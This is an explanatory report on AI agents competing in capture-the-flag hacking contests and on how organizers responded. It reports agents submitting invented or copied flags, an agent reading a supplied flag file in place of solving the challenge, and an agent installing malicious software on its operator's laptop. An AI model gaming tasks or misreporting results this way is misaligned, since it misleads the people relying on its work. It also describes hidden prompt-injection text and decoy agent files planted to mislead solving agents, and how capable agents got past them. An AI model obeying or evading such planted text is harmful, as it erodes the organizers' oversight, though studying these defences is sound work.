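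The players said they hadn't meant to cheat, and asked Carnegie Mellon to try to get the pages removed. They may well have been telling the truth, since someone who leaves an agent to solve a challenge overnight doesn't necessarily expect it to look for the answer online. But they had given the agent web access and the ability to submit flags, apparently without asking it to show how it had found them.

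Claude had submitted flags it invented at PlaidCTF a year earlier. The picoCTF agents instead copied fake flags from other people's pages. These are harder to detect by looking at the flag because they can match the contest's published format. Requiring a working solution with each flag would have exposed the problem in both cases.

These agents were noticed because the flags they copied were wrong. If a page had listed a real flag, the agent would have earned the points, and its submission would have looked like any other correct answer. Kearns and colleagues call this finding preliminary and don't say how many agents were involved, so it is unknown how often agents copied real flags.

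One team built a check for such shortcuts. In *24 Hours, 40 Challenges*, Orange and Wu describe an agent they entered in BearcatCTF, a contest run by a student club in Cincinnati in February 2026. An automatic audit reviewed the agent's work before submission if it had solved a challenge in under three minutes, so slower shortcuts would have escaped review. The audit caught the agent reading a flag from a file supplied with the challenge instead of breaking into a running service, and the system then had to solve the challenge properly.

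### How well other entries are documented

CTFtime confirms the BearcatCTF result. It lists Orange's team 20th of the 362 teams that scored, with 3,084 points, which is in the top 6 percent. The system used three Claude models: one planned the attack on each challenge, one carried it out, and one recorded techniques that had worked so the others could reuse them.

The agent solved 40 of the 44 challenges, according to its makers, but the four it missed were worth far more points than the rest. The winning team scored 4,415 points, 1,331 more than the agent, so those four were worth at least 1,331 in total. That is an average of about 333 each, compared with 77 for the 40 it solved.

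Orange and Wu, who built the agent, give contradictory accounts of the run. In one, they describe 24 hours of unattended work and say that a difficult pwn problem was among the unsolved challenges. Their *BearcatCTF 2026 Case Study* (2026) for Claw-Stack describes a 48-hour run in which the agent solved every pwn challenge and failed only on image challenges. CTFtime's listing confirms that the contest lasted 24 hours.

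It is also not entirely clear that the entry was autonomous, as claimed. Orange and Wu chose the order in which the agent received the challenges, starting with the categories where they expected quick results, which is compatible with an autonomous entry. But another page, Claw-Stack's *Top 6%. 40 of 44 Challenges Solved*, says that the result built on "deep team expertise" in three kinds of challenge. This may refer to knowledge that people put into the system beforehand or to help they gave during the contest. Help during the contest would make the entry AI-assisted.

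There is less evidence to check in the case of Jun Yamog, a software developer with no security training. *How I (my bots) went from developer to hacker in 2 hours* (Yamog, 2026), a conference abstract, describes how Yamog pointed coding agents at a contest two hours before it closed and rose from zero to fifth place. The organizers then kept the contest open for Yamog, who took first place among individuals over the next two weeks. Yamog chose the agents' targets and got them working again when their software environment failed.

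The abstract doesn't name the contest, so readers can't check its account against a scoreboard. If the account is accurate, the AI-assisted entrant placed fifth in the live contest and reached first place only in extra time. That would still be a striking result for someone who had never entered a CTF, and it would suggest that people other than expert players like Veria Labs' founders could do well with agents.

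Tenzai, a security company founded in 2025 that has raised $75 million, claimed in March 2026 that its agent was the first autonomous system to reach the top 1 percent in "six globally recognized hacking competitions". CAI had finished in the top 1 percent at Dragos five months earlier, though with some human help.

SecurityBrief UK's *AI agent from Tenzai ranks in top 1% of global CTFs* (2026) lists the six, which are mostly practice sites whose challenges stay online rather than contests with a common start and finish. A percentile on such a site compares the agent with everyone who has tried the site, including people who solved one or two challenges and left. Tenzai's chief executive nevertheless describes the people the agent beat as "more than 125,000 human experts". Contamination is also a concern because the challenges stay online. Tenzai says access to the solutions was restricted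 for some challenges, but the agent or its models may have seen solutions to the others.

Tenzai's announcement and the press report do not list the solved challenges, describe what people did during the runs, or give times that could be compared with those of human players. That makes the claim much harder to assess than Orange and Wu's 20th place. The claim also gives little indication of how the agent would do in a live contest. The agent may still be very good, and a high rank on these sites would not have been surprising by March 2026.

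## DEF CON and CODEGATE

The best human teams play harder contests than BSidesSF and picoCTF, and agents have done less well in them. At the DEF CON finals in August 2025, an agent solved three challenges in a side tournament, but language models were of little use in most of the main contest. In July 2026, an autonomous agent finished 18th of 21 in the finals of CODEGATE, a South Korean contest. DEF CON's finals are mainly attack/defence, which many players consider harder to automate than jeopardy. A 2025 study found that agents in this format often patched a flaw but failed to keep the service fully available.

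### An agent in the 2025 DEF CON finals

Twelve of more than 2,000 teams qualified for the 2025 finals, according to UBC Computer Science's *UBC wins fourth consecutive time at world-renowned "Capture the Flag" hacking competition* (2025). Claude solved nothing in that year's qualifying round. The finals also included LiveCTF, a knockout tournament in which players race one-on-one to solve a jeopardy challenge that should take a top player under an hour.

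Blue Water won LiveCTF with the help of an agent. A writer for SRLabs, who played for a rival finalist, reports that Blue Water's player started the agent at the beginning of each match and then tried to solve the challenge by hand. The agent solved three of the five challenges on its own and submitted the flags. In one match, the player was still working on the challenge after the agent had finished it. The player presumably solved the other two, though the writer doesn't say.

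Blue Water's entry was AI-assisted, although three of its solves were autonomous. The team published few details, but the SRLabs writer gathered from watching the streams that the agent was based on Devin, a commercial AI programmer, and that about ten copies ran in parallel. Some players thought this bordered on cheating, but the rules allowed it.

Blue Water finished second overall, behind Maple Mallard Magistrates (MMM), who won for the fourth year in a row. Carnegie Mellon University, whose students play for MMM, reports that MMM's lead shrank during LiveCTF. The agent may have contributed to the smaller lead, but LiveCTF was a small part of the contest and suited agents unusually well, because each challenge was short and separate.

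Include Security reports that players solved two challenges at these finals with major help from language models, which weren't particularly useful on the rest. It doesn't name the two challenges or describe how people and models divided the work. It is unclear whether the count includes LiveCTF, where SRLabs credits the agent with three solves.

### Challenges that still resisted

By December 2025, agents could apparently solve the cryptography challenges at hxp, another elite contest, without help. Include Security reports this from hearsay and gives no scores or logs. It also reports that agents still couldn't solve most challenges at hxp or DEF CON on their own.

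Include Security asked members of Organizers, a semi-retired top team, what still gave models trouble. They named "guessy" challenges, where the solver has to guess an arbitrary idea and there is little similar material to learn from. People tend to dislike these too. Models also had more trouble with attacks on symmetric ciphers, which use the same key to encrypt and decrypt, because fewer write-ups exist. They could also struggle with the internals of large software, especially when the documentation was poor or contradicted the code.

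These comments date from the spring of 2026, and models have improved considerably since. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest cyber range the UK's AI Security Institute had built. A cyber range is a mock network for practising attacks, so the result doesn't directly measure how well the models would do on DEF CON challenges. But whatever stopped agents in 2025 may no longer stop them.

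### The 2026 qualifier

The organizers of DEF CON's May 2026 qualifier allowed teams to use AI as long as people led the work. CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) describes the contest from the perspective of a joint Brazilian team of about 73 people. The team declared its AI policy as "HumanLedAi", solved 20 challenges and finished 28th of 686. The label suggests that teams could declare other policies, perhaps including one for autonomous AI, but CloudLabs mentions only the team's own.

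Agents were no help to the team on night-owl, a challenge built around a radio recording, supposedly from the handheld devices that students use to answer quizzes in class. The team found 68 short tones in the recording and expected them to contain student numbers and answers. An agent fitted the tones to a neat grid of 32 frequencies, and the players accepted this for a while, but it was wrong. When they ran out of sensible ideas, they had agents try many possible codes and groupings, but that failed too.

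In the actual solution, each tone stood for a single character on a much finer scale, and the flag appeared after discarding everything except lowercase letters and underscores. There were no student numbers. CloudLabs considers this a poor challenge because the signal didn't match the challenge's story, which makes it a good example of a guessy challenge. A member of another team later published a solution, but CloudLabs doesn't say whether that team used agents, so the failure may not apply to agents in general.

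The team did solve rfc1149a, with contributions from both people and an agent. The challenge was a set of photographs of paper strips printed with network traffic, and dozens of players helped type out or check the text. They needed an administrator's eight-character login cookie, but it was missing from the strips. One player, Henrique Marcomini, realized that the packet's checksum was still visible. A checksum is a short number calculated from all the data in a packet, so it rules out most possible values for a missing piece.

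The calculation worked only if every other character was right, including a date that was also missing. Two players tried wrong dates. A third asked an agent to work out the date from the packets' timestamps, which it did correctly. This cut the possible cookies from about 4.3 billion to 34,800. At 50 attempts a second, the rate the team used when it retested the method, trying them all takes less than 12 minutes instead of nearly three years. The solution depended on both the person's idea and the date the agent worked out.

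### The 2026 finals

Blue Water won the finals in August 2026 with 578,103 points, 27 percent more than the runner-up, according to Georgia Tech, which had nine students and researchers on the team. The previous champions didn't play because they had taken over as organizers, under the name Benevolent Bureau of Birds.

Georgia Tech's account doesn't mention an autonomous entrant or any rules on AI. Blue Water had used an agent effectively a year earlier and very probably used AI again, but it is unknown how much AI contributed to the win.

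Several of the challenges resembled kinds that players on the Organizers team had described as hard for models. Teams had to write programs in a language made of bird emoji, work with an invented computer architecture, and protect the 1994 web browser Netscape Navigator. There is little or no training material on the first two. DEF CON's organizers may have chosen them partly for that reason, although the event's challenges were already strange before agents could compete. One in 2025 involved playing sounds to make a simulated hard disk fail.

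### An AI entrant at CODEGATE

CODEGATE has run since 2008. In *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승*, a report for ZDNet Korea, 김 (2026) writes that the 2026 online qualifier drew 3,333 people from 88 countries, and that 20 teams from eight countries reached the 24-hour general final in Seoul. KAIST, a South Korean research university, and the Codegate Security Forum jointly built an agent that joined the final as an invited entrant. It worked on the same challenges as the human teams but couldn't win a prize.

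The agent was autonomous, according to *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경* (2026), the same journalist's report from the hall. It analysed the challenges, chose its strategy and looked for flaws without human intervention. Its position changed a great deal:

| Time since the start | Agent's rank among 21 teams |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 18th |
| 4 hours | 7th |
| 24 hours (final) | 18th |

The agent briefly rose above 7th in the first four hours. That rank probably overstated how well it was doing, because an official from Hancom Group, which ran the event, said that many teams had solved challenges but were still checking their answers before submitting them. Dynamic scoring also reduced the value of the agent's early solves as the contest went on. Even so, a fall of 11 places in 20 hours suggests that it ran out of challenges it could solve, as Claude had at Airbnb's contest.

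The agent finished 18th, ahead of three teams that had reached the final. But it had been invited, so the result doesn't show whether it could have got through the qualifier. The forum also ranked it second in the junior division, where 20 people under 19 competed individually for 12 hours. The two ranks are compatible because the junior field was weaker and the general teams could share the work among several experts.

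The human teams may also have used agents. 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, concludes that AI couldn't yet match human strategy and judgement on complex problems. But according to a subheading in the same article, the win came from a strategy of combining several AI models. If that is right, the agent lost to people who were also using AI, and its rank shows what those people added to AI rather than how people perform without it. It is also unclear which challenges the agent missed, and therefore why it failed.

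The Japanese team BunkyoWesterns won. It was also one of the six teams that combined to form Blue Water at DEF CON about two weeks later.

### Why attack/defence is thought harder to automate

CODEGATE's final awarded points for flags in separate challenges, so the agent had no service to defend. In an attack/defence version of the invented Lost Receipt challenge, each team would run its own copy of the shop. Finding the flaw would be as easy as before, but the team would also have to stop strangers from reading receipts while still letting customers see their own. Switching off the receipt page would stop the thefts, but the team would lose points for a broken service. An agent has no stored answer to check its repair against, so it may learn that it has broken something only when its score drops.

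The agent also has to find new attacks, because the original one stops working once other teams patch their shops. At DEF CON, teams' patches are public, and SRLabs' writer reports that some teams hide backdoors in theirs to catch anyone who copies them.

Attack/defence also removes the ceiling on scores that produced the ties at BSidesSF and picoCTF. For this reason, Debono (2026), writing for the security company OtterSec in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, favours contests that measure teams against one another. In attack/defence, a team's score depends on how well it does against the others, even if they all use the same model. The same is true of King of the Hill, another part of the DEF CON finals, in which teams submit competing solutions to one task and are ranked every round.

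Debono supports both formats but doesn't think either is safe from AI. Attack/defence already rewards teams that can copy attacks automatically, and agents could make the copying faster. A writer at SRLabs recalls that at the 2025 finals, nobody on the team knew enough about audio to solve the first stage of a challenge called Jukebooox, so they recorded another team's working attack, replayed it and collected flags. They also had a script that ran each attack against every opponent and submitted the flags it captured. An agent could take over much of this work without understanding the flaw being exploited.

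Some King of the Hill tasks are vulnerable to AI for a different reason. The SRLabs writer describes one in which teams compete to write the shortest attack code, with more characters banned each round. Debono considers such contests nearly lost to AI, because models are good at making many small improvements to something they can measure.

### What happened when agents played both sides

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested agents in attack/defence play in 2025 and reported the results in another of the Alias Robotics papers titled *Cybersecurity AI*. They ran 23 matches on a Hack The Box platform, each between two AI teams. Each team had one agent to attack and one to defend, both running Claude Sonnet 4. The teams received identical vulnerable Linux machines and had 15 minutes. The defending agent had full administrator access to its team's machine, while the attacking agent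 knew only the address of the opposing team's machine.

A team could earn up to 300 points for stealing flags and 200 for keeping its services available. The researchers counted results for all 46 team entries:

| Result | Entries out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender found a flaw | 28 | 60.9% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
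| Defender patched a flaw and kept full availability | 11 | 23.9% |
| The same, with no intrusion | 7 | 15.2% |

Patching was significantly more common than breaking in (p = 0.019), meaning a gap this large would appear only about 2 percent of the time if the true rates were equal. The comparison isn't very even, though, because repairing one flaw with administrator access is a smaller task than breaking into a machine from outside.

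The defenders' advantage disappeared when they also had to keep their services fully available. More than half of the defenders that patched a flaw lost availability points, often because they had changed unrelated settings, such as those for remote login. Of the 21 that patched nothing, only seven lost any. With so few matches, this difference could be due to chance, but on this platform a defender that did nothing was often better off than one that made a repair. Mayhem had benefited from a similar scoring feature in 2016.

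Availability also decided most of the matches that had a winner. The paper attributes three of the 11 wins to stolen flags, but its results show that in two of those matches both teams stole a flag of the same value and the winner had better availability. So only one match was won by attacking. Another 12 matches were draws, most often because neither team stole a flag and both kept their services running.

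Balassone and colleagues interpret the stricter results as near parity between attack and defence, and as evidence against the common claim that AI favours attackers. The sample is too small to support that interpretation. Attackers succeeded 4.3 percentage points more often than defenders who kept full availability, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 13.6 points in the defenders' favour to 22.3 in the attackers', so the results are compatible with a substantial advantage for either side. Under the strictest measure, defenders also get credit when the attacker failed to find a way in.

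The agents weren't fully autonomous, although they are described that way in the paper. People had to redirect defending agents that were working on the wrong thing and suggest other methods to attacking agents when a networking tool failed. The agents didn't always follow the advice. The short matches also left little time for an attack with several steps, and only one entry gained full control of an opponent's machine. DEF CON's finals, by contrast, last for parts of three days, and teams can keep working overnight.

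The study therefore supports one reason to think attack/defence is harder to automate: a repair must not break the service. No human teams played, so the study can't show how agents would rank against people. Claude Sonnet 4 is also now well out of date.

Anthropic's agents came seventh in the national collegiate defence final of April 2026, a more recent contest with people on both sides. The people attacking those agents used Claude Code. The Star reports that one attacker's agent spotted newly installed software on a student or AI team's machine, looked up the default password and broke in while the agent's operator was out getting lunch. Another attacker's agent installed malicious software on the attacker's own laptop because it had decided this was a good way to learn what the software did.

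## How organizers responded

As agents improved, contest organizers gave AI teams their own scoreboards, banned AI, asked players to disclose their use of it, or built contests for agents alone. On three consecutive weekends in March and April 2026, KalmarCTF, RITSEC CTF and UMassCTF each tried a different policy. RITSEC enforced a ban and disqualified just over 100 of about 800 teams, including most of the world's top-ranked teams that had entered. Its organizers caught many players who used AI carelessly, but nobody has found a reliable way to detect careful use in online contests.

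| Contest in 2026 | Policy on AI | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| RITSEC CTF | Players may not give challenge material to a model | Organizers investigated leading teams |
| BYUCTF | No AI help with solving | Organizers investigated until they had a clean top ten |
| LakeCTF | No generative AI at all | Trust |
| KalmarCTF | AI allowed, with an optional scoreboard for teams that use little of it | Trust |
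| UMassCTF | AI allowed, with an optional division that excludes autonomous agents | Trust |
| HalCTF | Autonomous agents only | Agents call the organizers' own model service |

### Tracks, settings and declarations

Hack The Box officially included agents early, with AI tracks in March 2025 and a separate AI event at NeuroGrid that November. Kearns and colleagues report that platform operators have begun to add controls, such as Hack The Box's settings for AI connections. Turning off such a connection makes agents less convenient to use but doesn't keep them out.

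A separate track for AI teams also works only if entrants have a reason to join it. NeuroGrid offered prizes to AI teams, which gave people who had built agents a reason to declare them. Project Nightfall banned autonomous solving, so declaring an agent there could only lead to a review.

NorthSec, a contest in Montreal, asked players about their use of AI on individual challenges. According to Apvrille and Cauquil (2026), in *Chain of Thought F's everybody*, players who found a flag with AI could report it through an MCP server or in their feedback on the challenge. In *CTFs and AI* (2026), Apvrille, who leads the organization of the French contest Ph0wn, sees two weaknesses in this kind of self-reporting. Players can submit the flag by hand and say nothing, and they may not know what to declare when a model helped only a little. DEF CON's qualifier in May required the work to be "human-led",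 which left similar room for interpretation.

### RITSEC's enforced ban

Students at the Rochester Institute of Technology run RITSEC CTF, a 48-hour online jeopardy contest. The 2026 edition began on 3 April. On the blog sylvie.fyi (2026), the challenges lead, who wrote 12 of the 36 challenges, describes the ban. A few weeks before the contest, the lead had played in another contest's qualifying round. Many players agreed afterward that nobody could place well any more without leaving much of the work to models.

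The published rule forbade using AI "to autonomously solve challenges". The organizers meant that players could read a search engine's AI summary or ask a chatbot to explain a type of attack, but could not give a model the challenge files or anything derived from them. A second rule required teams to submit each flag as soon as they found it, so a team that submitted several in quick succession could not use the excuse that it had been saving them up.

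The written rule prohibited less than the organizers intended. A player who worked through most of a challenge by hand and pasted one confusing function into a chatbot did what the organizers wanted to prevent, but could reasonably argue that the model hadn't solved anything autonomously. Some players later complained, with some justification, that the rules were vague.

The organizers planned for enforcement when they designed the challenges. Their lead wrote several that weren't very hard but had enough separate steps to take a capable person 20 to 30 minutes, while a model could understand them almost at once. Many teams seemed to solve one of them in less than ten minutes. The organizers treated such speed as a reason to investigate but never disqualified a team for speed alone.

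Next, the organizers asked suspicious teams to explain their solutions. Players who had done the work usually answered with enthusiasm and had opinions about the challenge. Most of the teams the organizers questioned instead sent polished, impersonal documents and scripts with typical features of model-written code. The organizers disqualified teams whose explanations were blatantly AI-written, but not those with merely doubtful ones.

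Most disqualifications came from players submitting invented flags, like those Claude had produced at PlaidCTF, without checking them. Someone working through a challenge would have no reason to arrive at such a flag. The organizers considered this evidence so clear that they disqualified the team immediately and asked questions only if it appealed.

These methods work best against people who don't check what their agents produce. A player who tests each flag and studies the solution before submitting it would be much harder to catch. Asking for an explanation tests whether a player understands a solution, but an agent may still have found it.

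### Who the organizers caught

During the contest, the challenges lead reviewed the top 15 to 20 teams every few hours. The organizers later extended the review to roughly the top 50, along with the leading academic teams and those from their own institute. They had no time to check everyone else, and the lead is confident that a full check would have led to many more disqualifications.

The final scoreboard supports that view. CTFtime (2026) lists 663 teams, presumably excluding the disqualified ones. Four have names beginning with "codex", the name of OpenAI's coding agent, and placed between 178th and 252nd, well below the range the organizers checked. Two of those names end in ten-digit numbers that, read as timestamps, fall about 28 and 29 hours into the contest, so a program very probably registered those two teams.

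Of the top 50 teams in CTFtime's world ranking at the time, 36 entered RITSEC. The organizers disqualified 28 of them, or 78 percent, compared with about 13 percent of the whole field. Part of the difference arose because the organizers looked at teams near the top of the standings, where strong teams were more likely to finish.

Team size probably contributed too, because one member's conduct could disqualify the whole team. If each player had a 5 percent chance of breaking the rule, a team of four would have a 19 percent chance of including an offender, and a team of 20 would have a 64 percent chance. Some appeals involved teams in which most members had followed the rules but a few had used AI and lied to their teammates about it. The 28 disqualifications suggest that most elite teams included someone who was using AI, but they don't show that most elite players were.

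About 20 teams appealed, and the organizers reversed one decision. The reinstated team, WombatWarfare, finished fourth, a high placing it would have lost if the decision had stood. One successful appeal in about 20 can't be read as an error rate, because the organizers were judging their own decisions and some innocent teams may not have appealed.

CTFtime lets players vote on how much an event should count in future rankings. In the 2026 vote, RITSEC received 54.11 out of a possible 72.96. Of the 47 ratings with comments, 27 were at least 70 and 17 were 3 or less. Supporters praised the organizers for removing teams that relied on agents, while one critic called the process "vibe banning". The vote is weak evidence of what players in general think, because three critical accounts posted an identical sentence and two supportive accounts did the same. Several people also complained that organizers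 were voting for their own event, and one commenter said that banned teams couldn't vote.

### Anthropic and Z.ai

AI companies apparently ran two of the disqualified teams. The challenges lead attributes jeanclaude to Anthropic staff and polap/molpha to a group from the Chinese company Z.ai. The Z.ai group identified itself when it asked the organizers to lift the ban. The lead is slightly less definite about Anthropic, but reports that someone there acknowledged the complaint and said the company was adding safeguards to prevent a repeat. Z.ai is not known to have replied publicly.

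The lead accepted that companies would test models on the challenges, even during the contest, but objected to their submitting flags and taking a place on the scoreboard of a small university event that had forbidden it. Anthropic had quietly entered seven contests in 2025 and published its results afterwards. In a contest that bans AI, a quiet entry also misleads anyone who reads the scoreboard as a record of what people can do.

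### BYUCTF's 65 bans

Brigham Young University's contest, BYUCTF, also prohibited AI help with solving challenges in 2026. In camel4.dev's *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (2026), one of the organizers describes working down the scoreboard to find ten teams that had followed the rule. The organizers banned 65 teams, including all of the top 21, and only two of the top 30 or so were not banned. The organizer had expected to ban five to seven of the top 25.

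The 65 bans are not a reliable count of AI users, because the organizers often found AI use hard to prove. Apart from AI use, the most common cheating they detected involved OSINT challenges, in which players search public sources for answers such as a photograph's location. These challenges limited how many answers a team could submit, so some players registered a second team to get more guesses.

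The previous year's organizers had disqualified very few teams, but the writer admits that they may not have been looking. Some of the increase could therefore reflect closer inspection, which also exposes ordinary cheating unrelated to agents. Most bans resulted from the actions of just one member of the banned team, so the organizers decided not to publish the list of banned teams.

### LakeCTF's ban on trust

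LakeCTF, run by students and staff at the Swiss university EPFL, has a stricter rule but does not enforce it. *The no-LLM policy* bans agents, chatbots and even automatic code completion, but allows translation software. The organizers argue that beginners lose motivation when their peers solve challenges with ChatGPT, and that challenge authors lose motivation when a model solves challenges they designed for people.

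Players had suggested milder limits, such as allowing only free models or allowing everything except agents. The organizers wanted an unambiguous rule, which would have avoided the argument at RITSEC about what "autonomously" meant. They also expected free models to improve until they could solve a challenge from a pasted file, which would make it pointless to allow only free models.

On enforcement, the organizers wrote, "We won't." Players can run a model offline on their own computers, so the organizers see no complete technical solution. They point out that CTFs have always relied on trust to stop teams from sharing flags or getting outside help. BYUCTF's experience suggests that teams break those older rules too, at least in a large online contest.

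Organizers could rely on trust much more easily at LakeCTF's final. EPFL (2026) reports that 80 people in ten teams played in person for eight hours. Every finalist team had already told the organizers that it wanted something done about AI. A few challenges also required physical skill, such as retrieving a plastic duck from a paddling pool with a piece of string.

The players EPFL quotes all enjoyed the ban, and one said CTF culture had lately become mostly about who had the better AI. But EPFL's article promotes its own event, and nobody has published a check on whether the teams complied. One organizer calls LakeCTF the first CTF to ban AI, though another acknowledges in the same article that regional contests had already done so.

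### Separate scoreboards at KalmarCTF and UMassCTF

KalmarCTF, held online on 27–29 March, let teams declare that they made little use of language models and appear on a separate scoreboard. According to sylvie.fyi, that scoreboard had no prizes, so teams had little reason to lie. In CTFtime's 2026 vote, KalmarCTF scored 74.00 out of a possible 74.955, far closer to the maximum than RITSEC. Only three of the 22 ratings with comments mention the separate scoreboard, all favourably. Most of the others praise the contest or its challenges, so the vote can't be read mainly as a judgment of the AI policy.

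Two weeks later, the University of Massachusetts ran UMassCTF with two divisions. Both used the same challenges, but each had its own website for registration and flags. UMassCTF's *"Old Fashioned" Division* (2026) explains that players in that division could ask a chatbot questions or have it write and debug scripts, but could not hand a challenge to an agent and wait for the flag. The organizers thought it would be invasive and counterproductive to use monitoring software or hide instructions to confuse agents, so they relied on the players' honour.

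They also tried to remove the reasons for cheating. The Old Fashioned division had no prizes, and only results from the Regular division counted towards the CTFtime ranking. RITSEC's results suggest that leaving out prizes isn't enough. It gave prizes only to American academic teams and students at its own institute, yet many teams ineligible for them seem to have broken the rule anyway, apparently for CTFtime points or out of habit.

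Removing the points meant that teams wanting both a human contest and a world ranking had to enter both divisions and submit the same flags twice. In the Regular division, they would rank against teams with agents. The human division gave players a more enjoyable scoreboard but left them at the same disadvantage in the world ranking, which many strong teams care about.

The organizers promised to publish their findings and said that the division might fail. UMass Cybersecurity Club's *Blogs and Writeups* listed no such post in early June, almost eight weeks after the contest, and none has turned up since. Comparing the two scoreboards for the same challenges could have shown which challenges agents made easier, although the comparison would have been imperfect because teams chose their own division, as at NeuroGrid.

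### Challenges meant to stop agents

Other organizers tried to obstruct agents through the challenges or the network. The French contest FCSC checked for the labels that AI software uses to identify itself to websites, and Hack10 put its challenge server behind a service that blocks AI traffic. Apvrille notes that neither measure can protect a challenge that players download and solve on their own computers.

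Ph0wn's organizers tested hidden instructions on Rogue Wave, an easy challenge about messages from a boat's electronics. They added white text to the challenge's PDF, which a person would see as blank space but a model would read. The text told the model that solving the challenge for players would stop them from learning, and supplied a fake flag for those who insisted. Claude gave that fake flag in a test in December 2025.

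The organizers also tried hiding the instructions deeper in the file, but the models then failed to read them. They abandoned the trick in January because they doubted it would still work in March. Later tests showed that they were right to doubt it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own still withheld the real flag, but it found the flag in 20 minutes when run in an agent with specialized CTF instructions. Sonnet 4.6 needed 4 minutes in the same setup. RITSEC's organizers also considered hidden instructions but decided that capable agents would ignore them.

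At the Swiss contest Insomni'hack, organizers gave one challenge a misleading instruction file of the kind coding agents read automatically. They misspelled its name as AGENT.md instead of AGENTS.md, so agents that look only for the standard name would have missed it.

Physical equipment worked better against AI at Ph0wn, though less well than the organizers had hoped. About 200 people had to share a few devices, so the organizers shortened the queues by handing out simulators or copies of the devices' software. Players then let AI work on these. One team used AI to find an unintended flaw and solved a challenge without understanding it. The challenges that resisted AI best were on old equipment with no connection to any other computer.

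Organizers also report that OSINT challenges are relatively hard for AI, which matches Include Security's experience at BSidesSF. Members of the Organizers team found that challenges based on guessing gave models trouble, but Apvrille thinks models usually guess better than people.

*The CTF scene is dead*, written by a former competitor in May, argues that such obstacles are temporary and that challenges built to frustrate agents often become unpleasant for people too. Rogue Wave supports the first point. The second depends on the challenge. An old terminal that players have to use in person can be fun, but an arbitrary puzzle with no clues usually isn't. The organizers of Anti-Slop CTF, listed in CTFtime's 2026 calendar, promised a whole contest of challenges that would resist agents and still feel fair to people.

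### picoCTF's move towards teaching

Carnegie Mellon responded to the fifty perfect scores at picoCTF by putting less weight on the global ranking. Kearns and colleagues doubt that organizers can continue to detect AI among thousands of anonymous players. They plan to keep the worldwide scoreboard to attract and motivate people, and to move serious comparison into classrooms and clubs, where players know one another and can agree on rules.

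The move towards teaching began before agents could play. picoCTF originally closed its website after each yearly contest. The 2019 contest drew 39,349 participants. Organizers later reopened the site for practice, and by late 2020 it had 115,879 registered users and 2,227 classrooms. Carnegie Mellon has kept the challenges open all year since then and is now turning picoCTF into a broader programme called CyLab Security Academy.

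The programme is developing a course on specifying and checking what an agent does, and challenges that require an explanation as well as an answer. It is also designing badges for students who progress through a series of related challenges. Kearns and colleagues hope the badges will be better evidence of skill than a contest rank because they reflect sustained work.

An unsupervised badge has the same weakness as the scoreboard, because an agent can complete the sequence of challenges and write the explanations too. The badges would be much more convincing if a teacher watched the student solve something or asked questions in person. Kearns and colleagues compare the problem with medicine and aviation, where candidates have to demonstrate their abilities under controlled conditions. Their system is unfinished and has no results yet.

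### Contests about agents

Some organizers made agents part of their contests' subject matter. Shellphish, the team that combined people and a machine at DEF CON in 2016, organizes the iCTF for high school and undergraduate teams with ACTION, an AI institute funded by the US National Science Foundation. The 2023 and 2024 iCTFs had AI themes but a traditional structure, according to iCTF (2026).

In March 2026, iCTF introduced what it calls agentic challenges, which made up 16 of the 39 challenges in the high school division. ACTION's *Scoreboard from the iCTF 2026* (2026) describes them only in general terms, as security tasks shaped by the growing role of autonomous agents. They were meant to prepare students for new methods of attack and defence. Anthropic funded the high school division's $6,000 in prizes. In a survey after another contest, Ph0wn, about 70 percent of players' requests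 for new kinds of challenge concerned AI, such as tricking a model with hidden instructions or building an agent.

Two side events at DEF CON in August 2026 went further. OWASP's *The Fine Print*, the rules for a contest in which players find and fix software flaws, encourages AI use as part of the intended workflow. AI Village's *HalCTF* describes a contest for autonomous agents only. Teams of up to five people prepared an agent, which then had to work alone for a set period.

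HalCTF's agents sent their requests to a model service that the organizers ran. If every team gets the same models and the same allowance, this arrangement could address the complaint that contests have become pay-to-win, because a high rank would reflect how well a team had built its harness. The arrangement would also make the entries properly autonomous, which organizers of ordinary contests can rarely verify.

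### Changing the scoring

The security company OtterSec committed $100,000 to experiments with new formats and became more reluctant to sponsor ordinary jeopardy contests. In the announcement, Debono argues that organizers can't keep up by making challenges harder, because an author may spend months on a challenge that a new model solves the day after its release. Debono sees a deeper problem in the format itself, where a challenge is either solved or unsolved, so once AI solves nearly everything, luck and spending decide the small differences that remain.

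Debono mentions several temporary remedies, including more in-person contests and live matches without AI in which players share their screens. KalmarCTF and LakeCTF have tried another, a steeper scoring curve, which widens the gap between the most and least valuable challenges.

Suppose a contest has 20 challenges and agents easily solve 19 of them. A team that relies entirely on agents solves those 19. A team without agents solves five of the 19, plus the hardest challenge, which no other team solves. If a challenge's value falls from 500 points to 100 as more teams solve it, the agents' team wins by 1,900 points to 1,000. If the value falls from 1,000 to 50, the human team wins by 1,250 to 950.

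The steeper scoring curve rewards people who can solve challenges that agents can't, but it doesn't help beginners, because the challenges they can solve become worth almost no points. It also stops working once agents can solve every challenge, which is why Debono doesn't expect it to last.

Debono prefers a challenge that measures how well each team does against the others. In June 2026, Debono ran one based on a first-person shooter. Teams had to work out how the game's software and network messages worked, then write cheats and bots to win matches. They took different approaches, and one player noticed a weakness in another team's bot and exploited it repeatedly. AI was allowed, but the best move depended on noticing something that rivals had missed even with their models' help.

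Debono said that the leaderboard reflected the effort teams put in and that many enjoyed the challenge. But it also rewarded skill at the game itself, not just at security, and Debono doesn't yet know how to apply the idea to web, pwn or crypto. The fund doesn't rule out older formats entirely. OtterSec helped sponsor LakeCTF's human-only jeopardy final.

### Whether open contests have a future

*The CTF scene is dead* argues that the open online format is finished because agents, though they still fail some challenges, solve enough that the scoreboard no longer measures human skill. The essay says that many leading teams now play less or struggle to reach the top ten, and that PlaidCTF no longer runs. Elite finals don't solve the problem, because teams qualify through easier rounds that agents can play.

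The essay is most persuasive about beginners. A new player used to see her progress on the scoreboard, which encouraged her to keep practising. If the teams above her use agents, she has to use one too or her rank will stagnate, and she may rely on it before learning the skills it replaces. Practice sites let her learn without that pressure, but they don't offer the same route from a first contest to a strong team.

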